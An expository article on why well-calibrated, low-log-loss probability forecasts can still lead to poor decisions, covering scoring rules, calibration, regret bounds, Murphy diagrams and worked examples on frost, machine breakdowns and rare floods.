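# When Good Calibration and Low Log Loss Fail to Produce Good Decisions

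## Forecasts, scores and decisions: the basic terms

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as rain tomorrow, a patient's relapse or a default on a loan. People judge forecasts in two ways. They can compute a score by comparing the stated probabilities with the outcomes, or they can ask how much the forecasts helped whoever acted on them, for example in money saved or crops protected. The two judgments often agree, and a good deal of theory explains why. But a forecaster with a trustworthy record and a better score than a rival can still leave the person or machine acting on the forecasts with worse results than the rival would have.

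The problem belongs to statistics and decision theory, and meteorologists worried about it long before it reached machine learning. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) notes that classifiers are usually trained to minimise a score called cross-entropy, or log loss. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text by minimising the same score. The problem matters in machine learning because people who act on a model's output may face costs that its training did not take into account.

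### Scoring a forecast

Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. His rule, now called the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The score for a whole record is the average over its cases, and lower is better.

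Log loss dates from the same decade. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over cases, and lower is again better. The forecast of 0.9 now scores 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not. In practice, log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme forecasts. For a yes/no event the Brier score never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

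Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, or, as *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) puts it, "Honesty is the best policy". They are also strictly proper, meaning that any other report gets a worse expected score.

An example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) shows why. An email is spam with true probability 0.7. If the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The 0.21 does not depend on q, and the other term is zero only at q = 0.7. The expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). Its slope is zero where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which is also true only at q = 0.7. The table gives the values for four possible reports, along with the accuracy of the yes/no call each one implies ("spam" if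 the report is above one half, a coin toss at exactly one half).

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Excess log loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 70% |

Excess log loss is a forecast's expected log loss minus that of the true probability. It equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a yes/no event with true probability p and reported probability q, it is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

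The accuracy column is the same for reports of 0.7 and 0.99. Both lead to the call "spam", which is right for seven emails in ten, although the second forecaster claims near-certainty. Roitman concludes that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, say more precisely that the error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report never does worse on average than another, but any report on the correct side of one half does just as well.

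The two dishonest reports in the table, 0.5 and 0.9, tie on the Brier score, but 0.5 does clearly better on log loss. Strictly proper scores agree on which forecast is best, but they can rank the others differently.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p it used, the event happened in a fraction p of the cases given that probability. Calibration is therefore a property of a record of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that outputting the true probability for each case is sufficient for calibration but not necessary.

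In a hypothetical valley, half of spring nights are cloudy, with a 0.1 chance of frost, and half are clear, with a 0.5 chance, so frost comes on 30% of nights overall. One forecaster works from an almanac and announces 0.3 every evening. Frost follows on 30% of those evenings, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling one night from another. A second forecaster looks at the sky and announces 0.1 or 0.5 accordingly. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second has any resolution, the degree to which a forecaster separates cases with different true probabilities.

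An average score splits exactly into three parts that correspond to these ideas:

score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

We compute them by grouping the cases by the forecast they received. The base rate, b, is the overall frequency of the event. For each group, w is its share of all cases, q is its forecast and f is the frequency with which the event happened.

| Part | In the Brier score | In log loss |
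|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | b(1 − b) | −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b) |
| Resolution | average of (f − b)², weighted by w | average KL divergence of b from f, weighted by w |
| Miscalibration | average of (f − q)², weighted by w | average KL divergence of q from f, weighted by w |

Uncertainty depends only on the events. In the valley it is 0.21 on the Brier score and 0.61 in log loss. The almanac forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so those are also the forecaster's scores. The sky-watcher also has zero miscalibration, but has a resolution of 0.04 on the Brier score and 0.10 in log loss, which lowers the scores to 0.17 and 0.51. Every strictly proper score for yes/no events can be split into these three parts, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the result to forecasts over any finite set of outcomes.

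A user with enough past records can correct a forecaster's miscalibration. If frost follows on half of the nights when the forecaster says 0.8, the user can read "0.8" as 0.5 and lose nothing from the miscalibration. But relabelling can't make the almanac's constant 0.3 informative about tonight. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) combines uncertainty and resolution into a single term, refinement, which is the score that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the forecaster's groups.

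A forecast can have better resolution than a rival and still get a worse Brier score if it is poorly calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues decomposed the Brier scores of day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. The ensemble model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which estimates probabilities by running many simulations, had a resolution of 0.044, better than the 0.032 of a reference forecast built from past climate records. But the ensemble's miscalibration was 0.066 against 0.022, so its total score was worse, at 0.266 against 0.234. Forecasting the season's actual rain frequency every day would have scored 0.244. Relabelling the ensemble's probabilities would have improved its score to 0.200, the best of the three. However, the sample is only 86 forecasts at one site, and the 0.200 is optimistic because the relabelling was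 fitted to the same data used to score it.

Ferrer and Ramos conclude from the decomposition that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful. They say researchers should use calibration measures only to diagnose a system they can still fix, and recommend comparing finished systems by the whole expected score under a proper rule. The almanac forecaster shows why calibration alone is not enough, but the example doesn't determine which proper score to use or whether a ranking by that score will suit a particular user.

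### From forecast to action

A decision task consists of a set of actions and a payoff for each pair of action and outcome. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes the standard small example, in which a user will lose an amount L if bad weather strikes but can avoid the loss by paying C for protection beforehand. If bad weather has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average, so protection is the better choice when pL exceeds C, that is, when p exceeds C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should buy it whenever p exceeds 0.1, even when bad weather is unlikely.

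The ratio C/L is the user's decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a higher expected payoff than not acting. The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming the forecast is true. The same definition applies to tasks with more actions, such as betting, where the bettor chooses how much to stake as well as whether to bet. Parry and colleagues note that any such task also generates its own proper scoring rule.

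Suppose a fruit grower in the frosty valley can light heaters for 20 a night and would lose 100 in a frost without them, so the threshold is 0.2. A grower who follows the almanac sees a forecast of 0.3 every evening, and so pays 20 every night to light the heaters. A grower who follows the sky-watcher lights them only on clear nights, for 20, and loses an average of 10 on cloudy nights. The overall average is 15 a night, and knowing the true probabilities would not lower it.

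Regret is the payoff lost relative to a stated better choice, usually the best action under the true probabilities. By that standard, a grower who follows the almanac has a regret of 5 a night, all from running heaters on cloudy nights. Gopalan and colleagues use a more lenient comparison, with the best rule that takes only the forecast as its input. A grower who hears only a forecast of 0.3 every night is right to light the heaters, so the regret on that comparison is zero. The grower also expected to pay 20 a night and did. A calibrated forecast can thus have zero regret on the second comparison but substantial regret on the first, so a claim that a forecast "guarantees no regret" means little unless the reader knows which comparison is being used.

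If the heaters cost 60 a night instead, the threshold is 0.6. Neither forecaster ever goes above it, so both growers leave the heaters off and lose 30 a night on average. The sky-watcher's extra resolution still improves the score, but it saves money only for growers whose thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Similarly, a forecast error costs money only when it moves the forecast across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a grower lights the heaters whether the forecast is 0.21 or 0.99 and spends the same amount, however much the two log losses differ. When an error does move the forecast across the threshold, its expected cost is the difference between pL and C, where p is the true probability.

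### What "diverge" can mean

Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, held that forecasts have value only through their influence on decisions. So in *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished the quality of forecasts, meaning how well they match what happens, from their value, meaning how much they benefit users. He warned that the relation between the two is not linear, and that higher quality may even go with lower value when a single number is used to measure all aspects of quality. People who say that prediction and decision "diverge" usually mean something like this. But "diverge" can refer to three different questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

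The comparison question is whether, of two finished forecasters, the one with the better score also earns more for a user who best-responds to either. The table of spam reports includes a case where the answer depends on the user. The true probability was 0.7, and log loss was lower for the report of 0.5 than for the report of 0.9. A user with a threshold of 0.6 should act, but would do so only on the report of 0.9, which has the worse score. A user with a threshold of 0.8 should not act, so the better-scoring report leads to the right action. More data would not remove the problem. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities scores best in the long run under every proper score, but that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record.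 The only remedy they see is to choose the score with the application in mind.

The training question is whether picking the model with the lowest log loss from a family of models also picks the one whose forecasts lead to the best decisions. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that minimising any strictly proper score leads to the truth if the family contains it and data are plentiful. The true probabilities then serve every user. If the family is misspecified, the true relationship lies outside it and every available model errs somewhere. The training score then affects where the errors fall, and they may fall close to the threshold that matters for the decision. Even when the family contains the truth, different scores can favour different models if data are limited.

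The use question concerns how the agent acts on a given forecast. A grower may believe the probability of frost is 0.5, know the price of heaters and fruit, and still not light the heaters. A language model may state a confidence of 0.9 and then act as though it had no confidence. A better score would not help in either case, because the agent is not best-responding to the forecast it already has.

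Different questions need different kinds of evidence. Theorems about best responses assume that the agent uses the forecast well, so they cannot show whether real agents do. A gambler's losses may come from poor probabilities or reckless stakes, and a researcher cannot tell which from the account balance alone. Retraining a model to reduce the losses from its decisions tests whether changing the training objective improves those decisions, and the result will depend on how badly the original family of models fitted the world. To study how agents use forecasts, a researcher has to record both what an agent believed and what it then did, and few betting or weather archives contain both.

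## What theorems guarantee to someone who acts on a forecast

The argument for leaving decisions out of forecasting assumes that each user knows the payoff of every action and chooses the one with the highest expected payoff under the forecast. The forecaster can then work on the probabilities alone, and one forecast can serve fruit growers, airlines and hospitals with different thresholds for acting. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, point out that this is also cheaper than training a new model for every task. Several theorems support this division of labour, each under certain conditions.

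### Payoffs are proper scores

When a grower best-responds to a forecast, the payoff depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so we can treat it as a score for the forecaster. The grower with the heaters pays 20 to run them if the forecast is above 0.2. With a lower forecast, the grower leaves them off and loses 100 if frost comes and nothing if it doesn't. This score is proper because a forecaster who believes the chance of frost is p can do no better than to report p, which leads the grower to the action with the lowest expected cost under that belief. It isn't strictly proper, since reports of 0.21 and 0.99 lead to the same action.

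The same argument works for any decision task. Hu and Wu also prove the converse, that every proper score is the payoff from some task. In their proof, the actions are the possible reports and the payoff is the score. Someone who believes p then does best by reporting p, which is what "proper" means. Foster and Hart call the equivalence well known and cite a 1971 paper by Savage.

A forecast that scores well but serves a user badly does well on the published proper score and badly on the proper score that the user's payoffs define. How far apart the two scores can be for an imperfect forecaster depends on how they are related.

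### One score, many thresholds

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe the relation exactly for yes/no events. Consider users who differ only in their decision threshold, c. For each of them, set the loss from an unprotected event at 1, so that protection costs c, and compare what the user paid with what they would have paid had they known the outcome. A user who bought protection for nothing has wasted c. A user who went without and was hit lost 1 but could have paid c, so the mistake cost 1 − c. A correct call costs nothing. Every proper score is, apart from technicalities, a weighted sum of these threshold losses:

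score of forecast q = ∫ w(c) × (loss of the user with threshold c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

Proper scores differ only in the weights w(c). Ehm and colleagues trace the result for yes/no events to Shuford and others (1966) and Schervish (1989).

For the Brier score, the weight is 2 at every threshold. If the forecast is q and the event doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold c is below q has wasted c. The integral of 2c from 0 to q is q², which is the Brier score. For log loss, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), and the same users contribute the integral of 1/(1 − c), which is −ln(1 − q). This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. It grows without limit towards 0 and 1, which is why log loss has no ceiling. A developer who trains a model on log loss is in effect serving a population in which thresholds near 0 and 1 count for much more than those near the middle.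 The grower cares about only one threshold, 0.2.

Ehm and colleagues propose plotting the threshold losses instead of adding them up. Their Murphy diagram has the threshold on the horizontal axis, the average threshold loss on the vertical axis and one curve for each forecaster. The table gives some points on the curves of the two forecasters in the frosty valley.

| Threshold | Almanac forecaster's average loss | Sky-watcher's average loss |
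|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.2 the gap between the curves is 0.05, which corresponds to the grower saving 5 a night on a potential loss of 100. The sky-watcher's curve never rises above the almanac's. Twice the area between the curves is 0.04, which equals the difference between the two forecasts' Brier scores.

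If one forecaster's curve is nowhere higher than another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score, and therefore for every decision task, including tasks with many actions. Each curve consists of straight pieces that can break only at probabilities the forecaster used, so for a given record this condition can be checked with a finite number of comparisons. A gap in a short record may be due to chance, and Ehm and colleagues add confidence bands when they compare two methods of forecasting wind speed at a wind farm.

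They also cite Holzmann and Eulert (2014), who proved that a forecaster who knows everything a rival knows and more does at least as well under every proper score, provided both make ideal use of their information. This is the situation in the valley if the sky-watcher also knows the almanac. But forecasters rarely make ideal use of what they know, so the curves can cross, and then the choice between forecasters depends on the user's threshold.

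### How much regret a given log loss allows

A developer with no other model to compare against may instead want a limit on how much any user could lose by trusting the model. For payoffs between 0 and 1, regret is at most the square root of twice the excess log loss. The proof has two steps.

Let p be the true probability and q the forecast. An action's payoffs in the two outcomes differ by at most 1, so using q instead of p changes its expected payoff by at most |p − q|. The best action under p therefore looks at most |p − q| worse than it is, and the action the user picks looks at most |p − q| better than it is. Because the user picks the action that looks best under q, its true expected payoff is at most 2|p − q| below that of the best action. Foster and Hart prove a similar bound for any finite number of outcomes and any bounded proper score.

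It remains to connect |p − q| to log loss, and the threshold weights do this. A user with threshold c loses |p − c| on average if c lies between p and q, and nothing otherwise. Excess log loss adds up these losses with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is never below 4. With a constant weight of 4 the sum would be 2(p − q)², so the excess log loss is at least that much. This is the yes/no case of Pinsker's inequality, which also covers events with more outcomes. Putting the steps together:

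regret ≤ 2|p − q| ≤ √(2 × excess log loss)

The bound also holds for averages over a whole record, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

An excess of 0.005 nats (the unit of log loss when we use natural logarithms) therefore allows regret of up to 0.1, a tenth of the whole payoff range. That excess looks tiny next to 0.69, the log loss of a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question. Because the bound on regret grows with the square root of the excess, the developer would have to cut the excess a hundredfold, to 0.00005, to guarantee regret of at most 0.01.

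A user can lose as much as the bound allows. Suppose the true probability is 0.55, the forecast is just under 0.5, and a user earns 1 for a correct yes/no call and 0 for a wrong one. The excess log loss is 0.005, which gives a bound of 0.1. The user calls "no" and loses 0.1 in expectation. But this user's threshold is where the error does the most damage. Anyone with a threshold below the forecast or above 0.55 loses nothing, so for most users the bound is loose. It is looser still for rare events, where the log-loss weights are far above 4. With a true probability of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.06, the excess is 0.033 and the bound is 0.26, but no user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose more than 0.053.

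A bigger practical difficulty is that nobody can calculate the excess from the log loss alone. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that a large loss may mean that the world is inherently random, or that it follows rules too complex for the model to capture, and one can't tell which from the loss. If a rival has a lower log loss, the excess is at least the difference between the two losses. But using the bound requires an upper limit on the excess, which this comparison doesn't provide.

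### Calibration and swap regret

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, so its definition does not involve the unknown true probabilities. Its guarantee concerns swap regret, the average amount per case that a user could have gained by replacing each action with the best single alternative for all the occasions on which they chose it. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commuter. If she has no swap regret, no other route would have been faster over the days she took route A as a whole.

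Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster is calibrated if and only if no user has swap regret from best-responding, whatever the user's payoffs. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, restate the theorem. To see why it holds, group the cases by forecast. If frost followed 30% of the forecasts of 0.3, then the best single action for that group is the best response to 0.3, which the grower has already taken. If frost actually followed half of them, a grower with a threshold of 0.4 left the heaters off on those nights and should have lit them. (This reasoning allows a different replacement for each forecast, as Foster and Hart do. If the replacement can depend only on the action, errors at different forecasts may cancel for some users, but not for all.)

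Foster and Hart show that if we use a user's own payoff as the score and split it into the parts described earlier, the miscalibration part exactly equals the user's regret. They also show that low miscalibration on the Brier score implies low miscalibration on every bounded proper score. For a yes/no event with payoffs between 0 and 1, a Brier miscalibration of 0.0025 limits every user's average regret to 0.1.

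However, swap regret compares the user only with rules that use the same forecast, so the grower has no swap regret even when using the uninformative almanac. A good calibration record is also not evidence that the forecaster knows anything about a particular day. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that an algorithm that uses only past forecasts and outcomes can become calibrated in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. As Hu and Wu explain, the algorithm has to randomise, because otherwise the adversary could prevent the event whenever the forecast was above 0.5 and make it happen whenever the forecast was lower.

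U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a weaker requirement than full calibration. It compares the user's results only with those of the best single action for the whole record. In an example from Hu and Wu, the event happens on half of the days, and a forecaster says 0.75 on those days and 0.25 on the others. No user does worse with these forecasts than with a constant 0.5, so the U-calibration error is zero. But the forecaster is badly miscalibrated, and a user with a threshold of 0.2 buys protection every day, even though it is unnecessary on half of them.

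Decision calibration relaxes the requirement differently, by asking forecasts to be right on average over all the cases in which a user takes the same action, rather than for each forecast value separately. This is enough to prevent swap regret, and it matters most when an event has many possible outcomes, because the number of distinct forecasts then grows very quickly. Rivkin and colleagues control the average error within the same groups of cases. For events with three outcomes, their algorithm runs in reasonable time and limits the average swap regret of every user with k actions to roughly √(k/T) after T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. A user who ran a good learning algorithm privately could expect about the same regret.

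Their limit gets weaker as the number of actions grows, whereas Hu and Wu's guarantee for yes/no events covers users with any number of actions. Rivkin and colleagues argue that this dependence on the number of actions is probably unavoidable when there are more than two outcomes, because removing it would also mean major progress on an old problem about calibration error.

### Calibration Decision Loss

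Forecasters are never perfectly calibrated in practice, so users need to know how much they could lose from a given amount of miscalibration. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a forecast and the frequency with which the event followed it. Hu and Wu propose measuring the user's loss directly. For a given task, they calculate how much more the user would have earned by acting on the observed frequencies instead of the forecasts. The Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such gain over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that CDL is at least the square of ECE and at most twice ECE.

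The range is wide because ECE also counts errors that don't move a forecast across the user's threshold. In one of their examples, a forecaster says 0.4 on half of the days and 0.6 on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the 0.4 days and 80% of the 0.6 days. The ECE is 0.2, yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 loses nothing. The forecaster's errors hurt only people with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8.

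With many forecast values the difference can be much larger. Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts spread evenly over 100 values, and each value is off by 0.1. The ECE is 0.1. But only about a fifth of the forecasts lie within 0.1 of a user's threshold of 0.5, and the user can lose only on those. Even if all of those errors lead to the wrong decision, the average loss is about 0.02. Hu and Wu use this fact to build a forecasting algorithm whose CDL shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T against any adversary, which is faster than any algorithm can make ECE shrink.

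Other measures of calibration can be close to zero even when users lose heavily. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who says 50.01% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Always saying 50% would be perfectly calibrated, and this forecaster is never more than 0.01 percentage points from 50%, so its error is about 0.0001 by some measures popular in machine learning. But a user with a threshold of 50% is wrong every day and loses the entire payoff, which is almost Hu and Wu's limit of twice ECE.

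Hartline and colleagues recommend adding random noise to such forecasts before anyone acts on them. In the example, the user's decisions would then be close to coin tosses, and right about half the time. If the forecasts are within ε of calibrated ones on average, the noise reduces ECE and CDL to the order of √ε. They prove that no other way of processing the forecasts improves on that rate in general.

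A serious drawback of CDL is that no finite sample can reveal its true value. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues show this in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) with a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. No exact value ever repeats, so with hindsight we can relabel each forecast with its own outcome, 0 or 1. The sample's CDL is then at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is zero. They also prove that every other measure either doesn't limit the regret of everyone who best-responds exactly or doesn't shrink to zero as samples from a calibrated forecaster grow.

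Their remedy is for users to change their behaviour slightly, by rounding the forecast to a coarse grid and best-responding to the rounded number. A version of CDL designed for such users has an estimation error that falls almost as fast as 1/√T, and the swap regret of a user who rounds this way is at most four times the value of this measure. Earlier proposals instead restricted the relabellings, for instance by never letting a higher forecast end up below a lower one. In experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, a measure of that kind stopped correlating with swap regret when the best relabelling broke the restriction, but their own measure still tracked swap regret.

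### Matching a better-informed rival

Foster and Hart study a forecaster who hears a rival's forecast before announcing one. The forecaster "calibeats" the rival by scoring at least as well as the rival would after the best possible relabelling. They show that calibeating a rival on the Brier score does not guarantee calibeating that rival on other proper scores, even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

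A stronger condition, complete calibeating, does carry over to every bounded proper score. It requires the forecaster to be calibrated within every combination of its own forecast and the rival's. One way to do this is to keep a separate record for each forecast the rival might make and to calibrate within each record. If the almanac forecaster could hear the sky-watcher, it would keep one record for the evenings when the sky-watcher announces 0.1 and another for 0.5. Its own forecasts would soon be close to those numbers. Foster and Hart prove that a user with bounded payoffs then has no regret in the long run and would gain nothing by also listening to the rival.

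This works only for rivals whose forecasts arrive in time. Omniprediction replaces the rival with a benchmark set of decision rules. The goal is one predictor that does about as well as the best of those rules for each loss in a large family. Gopalan and Hu describe how researchers obtain such a predictor through multicalibration, which means calibration both overall and within each of many overlapping subgroups. Someone still has to choose the benchmark, and the guarantee doesn't cover a rival who uses information that the benchmark rules don't use.

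### What the guarantees assume

The theorems in this section rely on the following conditions, although not every theorem needs all of them.

- The user knows the payoff of every action and best-responds to the forecast, or to a rounded version of it in the scheme of Bairaktari and colleagues.
- For the swap-regret guarantee to settle what a user should do, the user must have no relevant information beyond the forecast. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease forecast that is calibrated for the population but not for patients with a certain medical history. A doctor who knows the history should not take the number at face value.
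- Payoffs have a floor and a ceiling. If the payoff range is 1,000 instead of 1, the regret bound is also 1,000 times larger, and if there is no limit to what the user can lose, there is no bound.
- The payoff depends only on the action and the event in the forecast, and the user wants the highest expected total. A grower who must order fuel for a whole week needs to know how likely several frosts in a row are, and separate nightly forecasts don't contain that information.
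- The user faces the same mix of cases as the record. Excess log loss and calibration are both averages, and someone who meets only the hard cases may do much worse than the average.
- The action doesn't change the probability of the event, which is a safe assumption for someone carrying an umbrella but not for every user.

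## Constructed cases where the better-scoring forecast loses

The guarantees for people who act on forecasts hold only under certain conditions, and small invented examples can show what a user may lose when a condition fails. We choose the true probabilities in these examples, so we can calculate every loss exactly and rule out bad luck as the cause.

### Detail in the wrong place

A factory owner has four equally common kinds of machine, which break down in a given month with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.9. A breakdown costs 1, and a service that prevents it costs 0.10, so the owner's decision threshold is 0.10. Forecaster A cannot tell the first two kinds apart and gives both a probability of 0.10, while Forecaster B cannot tell the last two apart and gives both 0.7. Each forecaster gives the true probabilities for the other two kinds. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 0.10 is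 the average of 0.05 and 0.15, and 0.7 is the average of 0.5 and 0.9.

| True probability | A's forecast | B's forecast | Expected cost with A | Expected cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | | | 0.1000 | 0.0875 |

A's excess log loss is about 0.007 nats and B's is 0.051, seven times as much. B's excess Brier score is sixteen times A's. Yet the owner saves 0.0125 per machine by using B instead of A, and even the true probabilities would not lower the cost further. This is because B only fails to distinguish between machines that all need a service, while A fails to distinguish a kind that needs one from a kind that doesn't.

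A's forecast of 0.10 falls exactly on the threshold, so the owner could also leave the first two kinds unserviced at the same average cost. The result does not depend on this tie, since B would still save the owner 0.01 per machine if a service cost 0.09. But an owner with a threshold of 0.7 would save 0.05 by using A.

The scores can rank the forecasters differently from the owner because neither forecaster knows everything the other knows. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that the ranking can also depend on the score when forecasters use misspecified models or estimate their models from limited data. In one of his examples, one forecaster can foresee the ordinary fluctuations of an economic variable, and another can foresee only a crisis that occurs 5% of the time. Both make the best use of what they know. The crisis forecaster ranks higher under scores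 that put more weight on errors at low values of the variable, and lower under scores that put more weight on errors at high values.

Patton also finds such reversals in real forecasts of US inflation. Federal Reserve staff had the lowest squared error, followed by a survey of professional forecasters and then a survey of consumers. The order changed when he used scores that penalise overprediction or underprediction more heavily, although an honest forecaster would report the same expected value under all of these scores.

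His remedy is to tell forecasters exactly which score will be used to compare them. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) also recommends fixing the score before anyone looks at the data, so that an evaluator can't pick the one that favours a preferred forecaster. For the factory owner, the right score is the total cost of services and breakdowns. A publisher with many unknown users can use a Murphy diagram to compare forecasters at every threshold. In this example, the diagram would show that each forecaster is better for some users.

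Someone who thinks forecasters should leave decisions to the user could instead reply that the owner should use both forecasts. Together, A and B identify all four kinds of machine. For example, if A is 0.10 and B is 0.15, the machine must be of the second kind. The combined forecast therefore has no excess log loss and no regret at any threshold. Better prediction solves the problem here, but only because each forecast distinguishes kinds that the other does not.

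### Rare events with very large losses

A firm has many sites, each with a 0.001 chance of a flood in a given year. A flood would cost 5,000, and protection costs 2 per site each year, so protection is worth buying when the probability of a flood is above 0.0004. A forecaster puts the probability at 0.0001. The firm therefore goes without protection and expects to lose 0.5 per site each year. It loses 5 on average, 3 more than protection would have cost.

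The excess log loss behind this regret is only about 0.0014 nats. With payoffs that range over 5,000, the general regret bound allows a regret of about 265, which is too loose to help a firm deciding whether to spend 2. A rival forecast of 0.004 has a slightly worse excess log loss, 0.0016, but would lead the firm to buy protection and have no regret. The Brier score favours the low forecast much more strongly than log loss does, with the rival's excess about eleven times as large.

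A short record may not expose the error either. Even if floods are independent, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 site-years will pass without one. In such a record, the forecast of 0.0001 scores better than the true probability.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues more broadly against relying on probabilities of this kind. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) contrasts yes/no forecasts with payoffs that depend on the size of an event. A trader may believe that the market will probably rise and still sensibly bet on a fall, because a fall would be much bigger than a rise. Someone who knows only the probability of a fall can't tell whether the bet is good.

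Suppose a forecaster correctly states the probability that a loss X will exceed some level K. It is tempting to multiply that probability by K and treat the result as the expected loss from such events. But losses above K are larger than K, so the correct figure has a second term:

expected loss from events above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, for x from K upwards

As K grows, the second term becomes relatively unimportant for a normal distribution, but not for a fat-tailed one, in which very large events are much more common. The standard example is a power law, where P(X > x) falls in proportion to x^−α. The correct expected loss is then α/(α − 1) times the simple product, or 1.5 times if α is 3. If α is 1.16, which corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the land, it is more than seven times. If α is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed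 Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) places pandemic deaths in this last group.

The probability of an event and the expected payoff from it can also move in opposite directions. Taleb uses a lognormal variable, which is always positive and has a long upper tail. If we hold its mean fixed and raise its spread parameter from 1 to 3, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 7%. But the share of the mean that comes from those outcomes rises from 69% to 93%.

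One of Taleb's examples is XIV, an exchange-traded note that profited from calm markets and collapsed in February 2018. In his simplified version, a fund earns 1 − x² on a day when the price moves by x, and it predicts that the average move will be below 1. Over seven days with moves of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the fund makes 2. If the price stays still for six days and then moves by 5, the fund loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct both times.

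Taleb and his co-authors called assessing extreme risks through forecasting tournaments a "masquerade", and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert*. Tetlock and Mellers had worked on a programme that identified and trained unusually accurate "superforecasters" in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. They say the programme was never meant to measure extreme risks, and it used questions chosen to have probabilities between 10% and 90%. Its purpose was to make probabilities more accurate, and policymakers still had to decide how many false alarms to accept. In an illustration with roughly realistic levels of skill, a policymaker who wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 67% with ordinary forecasters.

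Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on probabilities. If nobody had to judge how likely a disaster is, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. The flood example supports this argument, because the firm cannot decide whether protection is worth 2 without some view on whether the chance of a flood exceeds 0.0004. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably improve judgments less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where the improvement stops.

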